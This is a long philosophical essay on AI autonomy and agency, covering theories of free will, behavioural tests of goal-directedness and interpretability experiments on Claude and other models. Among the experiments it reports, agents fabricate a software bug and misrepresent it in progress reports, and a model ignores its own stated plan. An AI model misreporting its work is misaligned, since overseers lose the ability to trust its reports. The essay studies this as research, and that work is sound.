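| View | Is Beth free after the brainwashing? | Is Ernie free? | What matters for a trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Whether it identifies with what moves it |
| Fischer | No | Yes | Whether what produces its actions responds to reasons and is its own |
| Gudmunsen's thesis | No | No | Whether the designers' acts or its own reasoning is the stronger cause |

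Fischer treats the two cases differently because the brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, while Diana overrode nothing. So on his view, it matters whether training creates a system's values or replaces earlier ones. A pre-trained model can continue the writing of both good and bad people, and it is hard to identify a single agent in it whose values later training could override. Retraining a finished assistant is more like the treatment of Beth. If the ticket company took a system that consistently put users' interests first and retrained it to favour whichever fare paid the most commission, the new preference would replace an old one, assuming the system was already an agent.

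The condition in Gudmunsen's thesis builds on an account by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the causal source of an action as the factor it depends on most reliably across different circumstances. This is normally the person's own decision, but in Ernie's case it is Diana's. A pothole might also be the causal source of a crash, and that would not excuse a driver who was looking at his phone. Gudmunsen therefore counts an action as lacking autonomy only if its causal source is something another agent did. On this view, evolution can shape human desires without making people unfree, because evolution is not an agent.

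Gudmunsen's condition also improves on the familiar reply that upbringing does to people what training does to machines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use that reply, and they are right that nobody chooses her first values, but upbringings differ. A child whose parents encourage her to be honest usually grows up to make decisions that depend more on her own reasoning than on anything they did, as the condition requires, while a child raised in a cult may not. A person also has inherited drives that her parents did not choose and that can work against their plans, a protection most AI systems lack. We therefore have to ask which kind of upbringing a particular system's training resembles.

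The thesis concludes that design generally undermines autonomy, with exceptions for designers who take care not to become the source of what their creations do. *Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen, 2025) emphasizes the exceptions. It argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Each standard reply to cases like Ernie's allows for a responsible designed agent, but some replies place much stricter constraints on how engineers could build one. The conclusion is that such agents are possible, which does not imply that any present system meets even the loosest constraints.

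### A published set of values

Developers have begun to publish what they want their models to value, so these theories can be applied to a real design. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants Claude to have. The company trains Claude on the text and also uses the text to produce and grade other training material.

Most of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have are general. It wants Claude to be honest, to care about the people it deals with and to avoid harm, and it usually explains its reasons and prefers good judgement to fixed rules. These values don't specify which train ticket to buy. If an agent system built on Claude chose a £45 refundable ticket because the user seemed unsure of her plans, Anthropic would have supplied something like concern for users, and the system would have had to work out which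 ticket that concern favoured. Such a system is closer to Courtenage's happy robot than to his example of a program that sorts faces and cannot add a category for the ones it likes.

The document also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make biological weapons. If training works as intended, a refusal to help with this depends on Anthropic's decision, almost regardless of how the system reasons about the request. Under the condition in Gudmunsen's thesis, the refusal would probably not be autonomous. But a lack of autonomy over a few actions is only local, in the thesis's terms, and need not make an agent unfree in general. Frankfurt would not consider even the refusal unfree if the system fully identified with it. Many decent people could not bring themselves to poison a reservoir, and that inability does not make them less free.

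It is harder to say whether the system can revise its values. Anthropic invites Claude to question the document and says it wants to know about disagreements. But it also wants Claude to keep to the prohibitions even when someone argues persuasively for breaking them, and to give very high priority, for now, to not undermining human oversight of AI. These values look close to compelled in Mele's sense, since the training aims to make them hard for the system to change through its own reasoning. Resisting argument can be reasonable, as it is for a pensioner who hangs up on every caller offering an investment, but she adopted that policy herself and could drop it.

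A user might change the system's other values within a conversation, for example by persuading it that honesty matters less than it had supposed. But the next conversation starts from the original view unless a memory carries the change over. The soldier's son needed years, and one continuous life, to become a peace activist. At present, lasting changes to the model's values must come mainly from the company, which can revise the document and train the model again.

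Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes Claude can be free in the sense that its actions coherently express a character it endorses. Anthropic also acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it chose the right values.

An endorsement of this kind raises two doubts. The first is about its history. Beth sincerely approves of her new life, but this doesn't reassure Mele, because the brainwashers produced her approval too. The second doubt arises even for Frankfurt, who requires that an agent really identify with what moves it. If a model writes "these values are my own", the sentence might have no connection with whatever produces its actions. On a structural theory like Frankfurt's, the endorsement can come from training, but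 it has to exist. It would have to affect what the system does when nobody has asked about its values, for instance by leading it to correct a purchase that went against them.

### Willing servants

The worry is strongest when developers instil a wish to serve. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski, whose argument Gudmunsen's thesis discusses, considers artificial people programmed to find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. Such a servant might be able to reflect on its desires and still be very unlikely to choose another career. Chomanski regards this as manipulative because the programmers have left the servant with practically one option and ignored its capacity to respond to reasons. Maciej Musiał goes further, holding that anyone who intentionally designs an artificial person manipulates it, whatever the design.

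Neither concludes that the servant must lack autonomy. Gudmunsen points out that both assume a structural theory, on which an agent that wholeheartedly wants its work can be autonomous regardless of how it came to want it. On a historical theory, the servant looks much more like Ernie, because the programmers are the source of nearly everything it does.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2025) argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. If the ticket system has no moral status, training it to be helpful wrongs nobody. If it does, its willingness is a poor defence for the developers, because they set out to make it willing.

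Someone whose autonomy has been violated can still have some. Parents who raise a daughter to want nothing except to run the family shop may have wronged her badly, but she may still run it freely at forty.

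## Behavioural tests of agency and their limits

Arguments about design and upbringing assume that there is an agent whose freedom might be limited by training. An obvious way to check whether a system is an agent is to watch what it does. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator questions them by teleprinter to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying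 the machine after five minutes of questioning.

Turing meant success in the imitation game to count in a machine's favour. He accepted that a machine that failed might still think, but in a way so different from ours that the interrogator could identify it.

Turing's test concerns thinking, and he mentions free will only in passing. He notes that people sometimes attribute free will to a computer with a random element, though he would not use the phrase himself. An observer usually cannot tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi would look the same. So a conversation cannot show whether a chatbot's words are undetermined. At most, it can provide evidence that the chatbot understands things and responds to reasons.

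The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion" by asking questions. He imagines an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet says "a summer's day" when "a spring day" might do as well. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that anyone would dismiss answers of this quality as an easy trick if the machine could keep them up.

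A chatbot could probably pass a similar examination on its poem about rain. If asked why the roof is tin and not thatch, it might say that rain on thatch makes hardly any noise. This good answer is some evidence that the chatbot has a grasp of roofs and rain, but much weaker evidence about why "tin" is in the poem, because the chatbot produced the explanation afterwards and could have defended "slate" just as well.

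### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to perform. If this is true of all machines, the ticket system's choice of the £45 fare really belongs to whoever gave the order.

Turing replied that people may not originate anything either, if originality excludes whatever grew from teaching or followed from general principles. He added that machines often surprised him. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his own mind rather than to the machine, and he answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a machine, a book or a person. He also thought the objection wrongly assumed that someone who knows a rule knows everything that follows from it, when working out the consequences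 can produce something new.

The reply that machines can surprise us is weak. Turing describes a small program he wrote for a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to study its outputs and predict the next one. Presumably nobody could, but it would be odd to say that the program originated anything.

Turing's better reply is that machines can learn. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to know little about what was happening inside it. Language models fit this description well, since their developers know how to train a network but could not have written instructions for producing the particular poems it writes. Lovelace's objection, as she worded it, therefore fails for trained models. Her successors can still object that the developers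 chose what to reward. This objection concerns where a system's values come from, which no conversation with the system could settle.

### Block's look-up table

Something that does not think might still get a perfect score in Turing's game. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block first describes a real program, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, which searched each remark for key words. "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. This shows how easily people can be fooled, but a more careful judge would soon have exposed the program.

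Block therefore imagines a machine that no judge could find out. He starts from the fact that two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every one of them in which the second party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

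1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence.

It continues like this until the hour is up. The machine responds sensibly to anything the judge says, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. The programmers would only need to extend the list for a longer test.

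The example applies to actions as well as conversation. An imaginary ticket system could have a table listing the right purchase for every possible combination of request and booking page. It would buy refundable fares when the user's plans were uncertain and cheap ones when they were firm, however she phrased her request. Whoever filled in the table would have compared the fares years earlier, but nothing in the system would compare them or aim to save anyone money.

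Block refutes the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, and with it the claim that this capacity is enough for intelligence. His argument requires only that some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking it up, do not count as intelligent. He does not claim that an intelligent being must work as we do, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians who wrote for our journals unintelligent because they processed information quite differently.

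Block does not deny that behaviour is evidence. He considers the objection that his lookup-table machine could never exist. There are roughly 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, so a merely possible machine is enough to refute it. This is a good answer, but it limits what the example shows about actual systems. Since nobody could build the full table, an actual system that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever we choose must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

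In this way, we can rule out that a chatbot uses the full table, but not that it uses some other kind of retrieval. Block suggests that a hybrid machine, which combines a modest set of stored conversations with some tricks, might do as well as most people. A language model could similarly combine remembered passages with some general procedures, and we might not be able to tell from an ordinary conversation which of these produced a given reply.

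Block rejects the conclusion some people draw from his example, that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents helped to produce it. He adds in a footnote that the table would be equally stupid if it had arisen by cosmic accident. The extreme simplicity of its processing disqualifies it, and a trained network might not share that fault.

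A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is plausible if we count everything the machine might do over an unlimited time, since its list eventually runs out. Block answers a similar objection by pointing out that people also die, so nobody could pass a five-hundred-year test. If we say that a person could in principle have gone on, we have to refer to her memory and how she processes language, and so to internal processes again.

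### Agent or device

A conversation test assesses a system as a whole, but researchers have since tried to measure one part of agency, the pursuit of goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Given a record of behaviour, they calculate how probable each description is.

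The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It can be described as a device, whose next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, or as an agent, which takes the best route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Each description starts with a probability of one half, which rises or falls according to how well the description predicts the moves.

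| What the triangle does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, almost certainly |
| Follows the walls, turning whenever one is in front of it | Device, almost certainly |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, with a probability of about 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent, almost certainly |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

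A simple reflex predicts the path of the triangle following the walls better than a desire to avoid them does. The method can also recognise an incompetent agent, because even a roundabout route to a distant balloon is hard to explain by reflexes.

In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test rated the triangle as almost certainly an agent when Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally change their minds, but otherwise the device description fitted its movements better. The result therefore depends on what kinds of agent and device the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and say that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

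They also point out that it can make sense to explain even a purely reactive system in terms of goals. The main network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing its weights would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

### Adding an imitator

The choice of rival descriptions matters more for language models than for triangles. Suppose something makes five moves on a grid, each in one of four directions. A goal-seeker would make each observed move with probability 0.6, and a random device with probability 0.25. The probability of all five moves is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.0778, for the goal-seeker and 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.00098, for the random device. If the two were equally likely at the start, the probability that it is a goal-seeker is now 0.0778 ÷ (0.0778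 + 0.00098), or about 0.99.

An imitator that has learned from thousands of recordings of goal-seekers could also make each of these moves with a probability of 0.6.

| Description | Chance of the five moves | Probability with two candidates | Probability with three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 0.0778 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Random device | 0.00098 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Imitator | 0.0778 | – | 0.50 |

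The behaviour is the same in both calculations, but the probability of a goal-seeker falls from near certainty in the first to about one half in the second. More moves of the same kind would not help distinguish a goal-seeker from an imitator, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

Orseau and colleagues mention a general version of this difficulty. If we count every computer program as a device, one of those programs works out what an agent would do and then does it. The device description will then be at most slightly worse than the agent description, however long we watch. This did not affect their test of the triangle, because the devices they considered had only simple reflexes. A language model is different because we know it learned from an enormous record of people pursuing goals.

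### Goals and abilities

Later measures try to make the idea of a goal more precise. According to Arghal and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how well an assumed goal predicts a system's behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a system's behaviour looks close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. The reward functions need some restriction like this because any behaviour is optimal for a function that rewards exactly that behaviour.

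A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the abilities one has for a given goal. Their score compares three results:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

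Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 14 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model reaches 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14), or 0.5. A model with weaker abilities would still score 1 if it used them fully.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. Everitt and colleagues first assessed what the models could do by giving them the parts of each task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then gave the models whole tasks, such as building two towers of nearly equal height while random events sometimes changed the models' actions.

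Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most built worse towers than they could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model rather than luck with one task.

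Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may pursue every goal weakly, or it may be pursuing another goal as well. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which would conflict with measuring the same block twenty times. People make similar compromises when they are tired.

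A high score is also ambiguous evidence of freedom, because the experimenters set the goal. A system that devoted all its abilities to whatever task it was given would score 1 and be an ideal tool. An agent with its own goals might score lower because it cared more about those goals than about stacking blocks.

### The useless key

We can test whether a system acts for a reason by removing the reason and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Psychologists use this method to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat keeps pressing as before, the pressing is probably a habit.

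Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They showed it a grid as text and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another version, they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs.

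The drop from 100 to 17 per cent is good evidence that fetching the key depended largely on whether the key was needed. Kokko's kleptomaniac, by contrast, steals whether or not she has a reason to. But 17 per cent is still too high for a system that responds only to reasons. In the version without a door, three-quarters of the model's wrong moves were towards the key.

The key also affected the model's behaviour when picking it up required no detour. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on identical grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

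A system can make a wrong move even when its goal influenced the choice. Block describes an older objection by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach to defining mental states by behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer only if she believes it is ice cream and not a joke cone full of axle grease. Actions depend on beliefs and desires together, so different combinations can produce the same action. The ticket system might buy the £45 fare to protect the user against a change of plans, or because it misread that fare as the cheaper one. Similarly, the model on the grid may have taken a wrong turn because it had lost track of a wall. Arghal and colleagues had to examine its internal states to investigate that possibility.

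### Rewording the choice

A preference should also survive changes that make no difference to the options. If the ticket system prefers refundable fares, it should still choose one when the booking page lists the fares in the opposite order or calls the £45 ticket "flexible". In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) includes this in his definition of agency, which requires a system to adapt robustly to many environments in pursuit of coherent goals. He notes that language models may not meet this requirement because irrelevant features of a prompt can change what they do. Agency is one of his conditions for personhood, and he finds the evidence on whether language models meet those conditions "surprisingly inconclusive".

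Arghal and colleagues found more stability than this might suggest. They rotated the grids, reflected them, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes altered the text the model read but not the difficulty of the task, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This supports the view that the model was pursuing the goal square, but the goal came from the prompt and the world was very simple. The result does not show that a model's preferences about honesty or money would be equally stable.

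Some changes of wording are relevant, however, because they give a model a reason to act differently. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The encouragement improved its towers somewhat and the discouragement made them worse, particularly with five blocks. The model's preference may depend on a turn of phrase, or it may be responding to a reason, since an answer that doesn't matter deserves less effort. To tell the difference, experimenters would have to compare wordings that express the same reason with wordings that express different ones.

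Researchers also distinguish stated preferences, which a system reports when asked, from revealed preferences, which it shows through its choices. Marks and colleagues found a revealed preference in their coin-toss test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the harmless outcome although nobody had asked what it preferred.

In the experiment with blocks, a model's actions sometimes did not match what it wrote. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without doing so, which made its tower worse. People often act against their own better judgement in this way, so the mismatch does not prove that the model had no goal. But the model's statement about measuring was a poor guide to what it would do next.

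### Does human training data spoil the tests?

All these tests face the objection that language models learned from human text, which is full of people who want things and try to get them. A language model may only be imitating them, like the imitator in the invented example. The test itself may even be in its training data, which probably includes Turing's questions about the summer's day.

The objection is a good reason to give little weight to behaviour that is common in the training data. But imitation and the pursuit of a goal lead to different behaviour when a situation is new, or when an experimenter changes something that matters for the goal but leaves the situation looking familiar.

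Suppose someone blocks the usual route in the invented grid. At each move, the goal-seeker takes the detour with probability 0.6, and the imitator, which mostly repeats familiar routes, with probability 0.2. After three moves along the detour, the probability that we are watching a goal-seeker rises from 0.50 to about 0.96, an increase that no number of ordinary moves could produce.

The experiment with the useless key was a test of this kind. A system that merely copied what players do in games would presumably have kept collecting keys after the door was gone, but the model mostly stopped. It kept collecting them in 17 per cent of runs, which shows the influence of the training data. The experiment therefore detected contamination and put a rough limit on it, for one model and one kind of task.

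Experimenters could do the same with train tickets by offering a £45 ticket that is labelled refundable but costs £50 to refund. A system that had only learned to associate uncertain plans with the word "refundable" would buy it. A system that was trying to protect the user from a loss would notice the charge and buy the £38 ticket. If a system avoided many such traps, with fees, deadlines and conditions that no real railway uses, simple imitation would become a poor explanation of its choices.

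This reply has two limits. First, it is hard to be sure that a test is new to a model trained on so much text, since even an odd refund rule may resemble one in its training data. Second, Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues the goal as well as possible and carries it over perfectly to new surroundings. They doubt that language models satisfy these assumptions.

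The other limit concerns imitators much better than the one in the example. Block describes a robot that looks like you and contains a computer with a complete theory of your psychology. When someone asks it to name its favourite philosopher, the computer works out that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot says it. Block thinks the robot is not thinking your thoughts, because it only calculates what they would lead you to say. A ticket system could similarly work out what a careful traveller would buy in any circumstances, and then buy it.

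Such a system would pass every test with unusual fares and blocked routes. Someone who accepts a behavioural criterion of agency would say that it pursues the traveller's interests, because it reliably does whatever serves them, while someone who agrees with Block would say that it only predicts what a person pursuing those interests would do. Observing more purchases could not show which of them is right, because both would expect the same purchases.

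## Evidence from inside the models

Two ticket systems that always make the same purchases can still work differently inside. One might only look up each purchase, like Block's machine, while the other might be a planner that represents both fares, works out what each might cost, and buys one because of the result. Under a functional criterion, a system is an agent only if one internal state works as a belief about the fares, another works as a preference, and together they cause the purchase.

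Such states are easier to look for in a model than in a brain, because researchers can record every number in the computation, rerun it, and change part of it. Asking the model about them is a poor substitute, because it may not know how it works. As Anthropic points out, even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

### Reading a state from the numbers

At each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer reads and updates. The simplest instrument for reading them is a probe. To build one that detects whether a traveller's plans are uncertain, a researcher would take these steps:

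1. Collect many requests from people with uncertain plans and many from people with firm ones.
2. Record the model's activations at one layer for each request.
3. Average each group and subtract one average from the other, which leaves the pattern that separates them.
4. Measure how closely the activations for a new request match that pattern.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 4) for uncertain plans and (1, 4) for firm ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number matters, and a new request with activations of (4.5, 1) would count as uncertain.

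A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, an engineer can work out a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, even though the noise doesn't make the car move.

Another problem is that a probe trained on true and false sentences to detect belief may pick up something else that separates them, such as how often similar sentences occur in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann think that a model might develop something like beliefs, but they called their 2024 paper on the subject *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A pattern that tracks truth must reverse when "not" is added to a sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines this kind of consistency under logical transformations and in question answering. Even a perfectly consistent pattern would be a belief only if it also guided what the model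 said and did.

### Changing a state to see what follows

Researchers test whether a state has effects by altering it and letting the computation continue. This is close to a direct test of List's condition of causal control, because they change only the state and keep the input fixed.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran many such interventions on Anthropic's Claude models. They first needed a pattern for each concept. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. They call this method the Jacobian lens. For any layer, it gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, including words it never says.

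Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". The prompt doesn't mention spiders, but "spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, swapping the step for a random alternative from the same category produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the step to reach the answer, rather than that the "ant" pattern already contains a little of "6" and swapping it changes the answer directly.

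Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku by a different method. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", components that often stand for a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They then tested their hypotheses on the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that led to "Austin" without the step through Texas. Block thought roughly this mixture of stored answers and general procedures might fool most people, but a pure look-up table would have no Texas step to replace.

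A belief also has to be available for many purposes. Someone who believes she is in France uses that belief to choose a language, a currency and a train. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for questions about countries and worst for those about numbers.

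These states therefore function partly as beliefs, but the lens shows only a collection of words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them. For the ticket system, the lens might show "refundable", "£45" and "£38" whichever fare the system took to be refundable, but a belief about this would have to specify the fare.

### Information that is present but unused

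In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it performed different tasks.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
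| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four tasks, and the results were similar for eight passages. A probe would have detected the same information each time without showing that only the first two tasks depended on that pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens picks out the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which one theory of consciousness describes as the place where the brain makes information available to many processes at once. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When they removed its strongest patterns across many layers, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost all the questions with a hidden step, and its sonnets became much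 worse. So if J-space states are what make a system an agent, much fluent conversation is closer to habit than to deliberate action.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, though the company invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with the team and that the work changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the method more than the findings about Claude, and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

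### Planning a rhyme

The chatbot's tin roof raised the question of whether anything in the system was directed at a goal. Rhyme is a good test case, because a poet who does not think of the rhyming word until the end of the line may find that nothing fits. A model that produces one token at a time could also leave the rhyme until the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to fit.

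Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The same kind of intervention at any other position had no effect on the final word. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

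They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan. They say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. But a different method found similar evidence in a newer Claude model. Gurnee and colleagues swapped a planned "fight" for "light", and the line changed from "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

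A planned word does much of what an intention does, since it settles how the line will end and shapes the steps towards that ending. The model plausibly meets List's condition of causal control for that word. It also satisfies Kant's looser description of art, since it represented the word before writing it. His stricter definition requires a will that acts on reasons, and here the reason for rhyming came from the request. The plan also covered only one line, whereas the ticket system would have to keep its aim through a search, a comparison and a payment.

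### From plans to choices and values

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more like the ticket purchase. They showed the model a record of choices between A and B that ended with A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to repeat the choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the lens before the model answered, and swapping the patterns for these words reversed the choice in both directions. A state with the role of a decision therefore changed what the model did. But the experiment does not show that the outcome mattered to the model, because the happiness was only a word in the prompt.

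Another experiment tested whether values from training guide a model even when nobody asks about them, as Frankfurt's theory of freedom would require. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then gave it 27 records of work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and asked for progress reports without mentioning ethics. They scored the reports from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for explicitly presenting it as real.

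The average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. After the training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" were also more prominent in the lens before the model began its report. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. So concepts that the model had learned to use in its reflections also made it more honest when nobody asked it to reflect. On a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, removing such patterns undid only part of the improvement. These results would satisfy a functional criterion for having a value that guides action. Frankfurt's theory requires more, because an agent can be moved by a concern for honesty without identifying with it.

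A preference can also be present without determining the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it appeared to pick the outcome it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, which suggests that the model registered a conflict with its own preference, yet in 88 per cent of cases it went on to argue for the rejected outcome. When the opening instead contained a factual error or attributed an obviously wrong preference to somebody else, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time.

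The lens also provides evidence about whether a language model only ever plays roles. When Claude took on one of 40 other characters, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly as it began to reply. This rarely happened when it answered as Claude, and it did not happen in the base model. The model therefore distinguishes internally between an assigned role and its usual one. That doesn't settle whose preferences these are, since the usual Assistant could itself be a role that post-training made the default.

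### Can a model report its own states?

An agent that can answer for its actions needs some access to its own intentions. A chatbot's claim to have such access is poor evidence that it does, so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted known internal states into Claude models and checked whether the models' self-reports changed accordingly.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not infer that state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state before reporting it. A model that says "love" only because someone has activated that concept fails the last condition. Lindsey did not test this condition directly but asked whether the model detected an injected thought, since answering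 "yes" requires more than a tendency to say a particular word.

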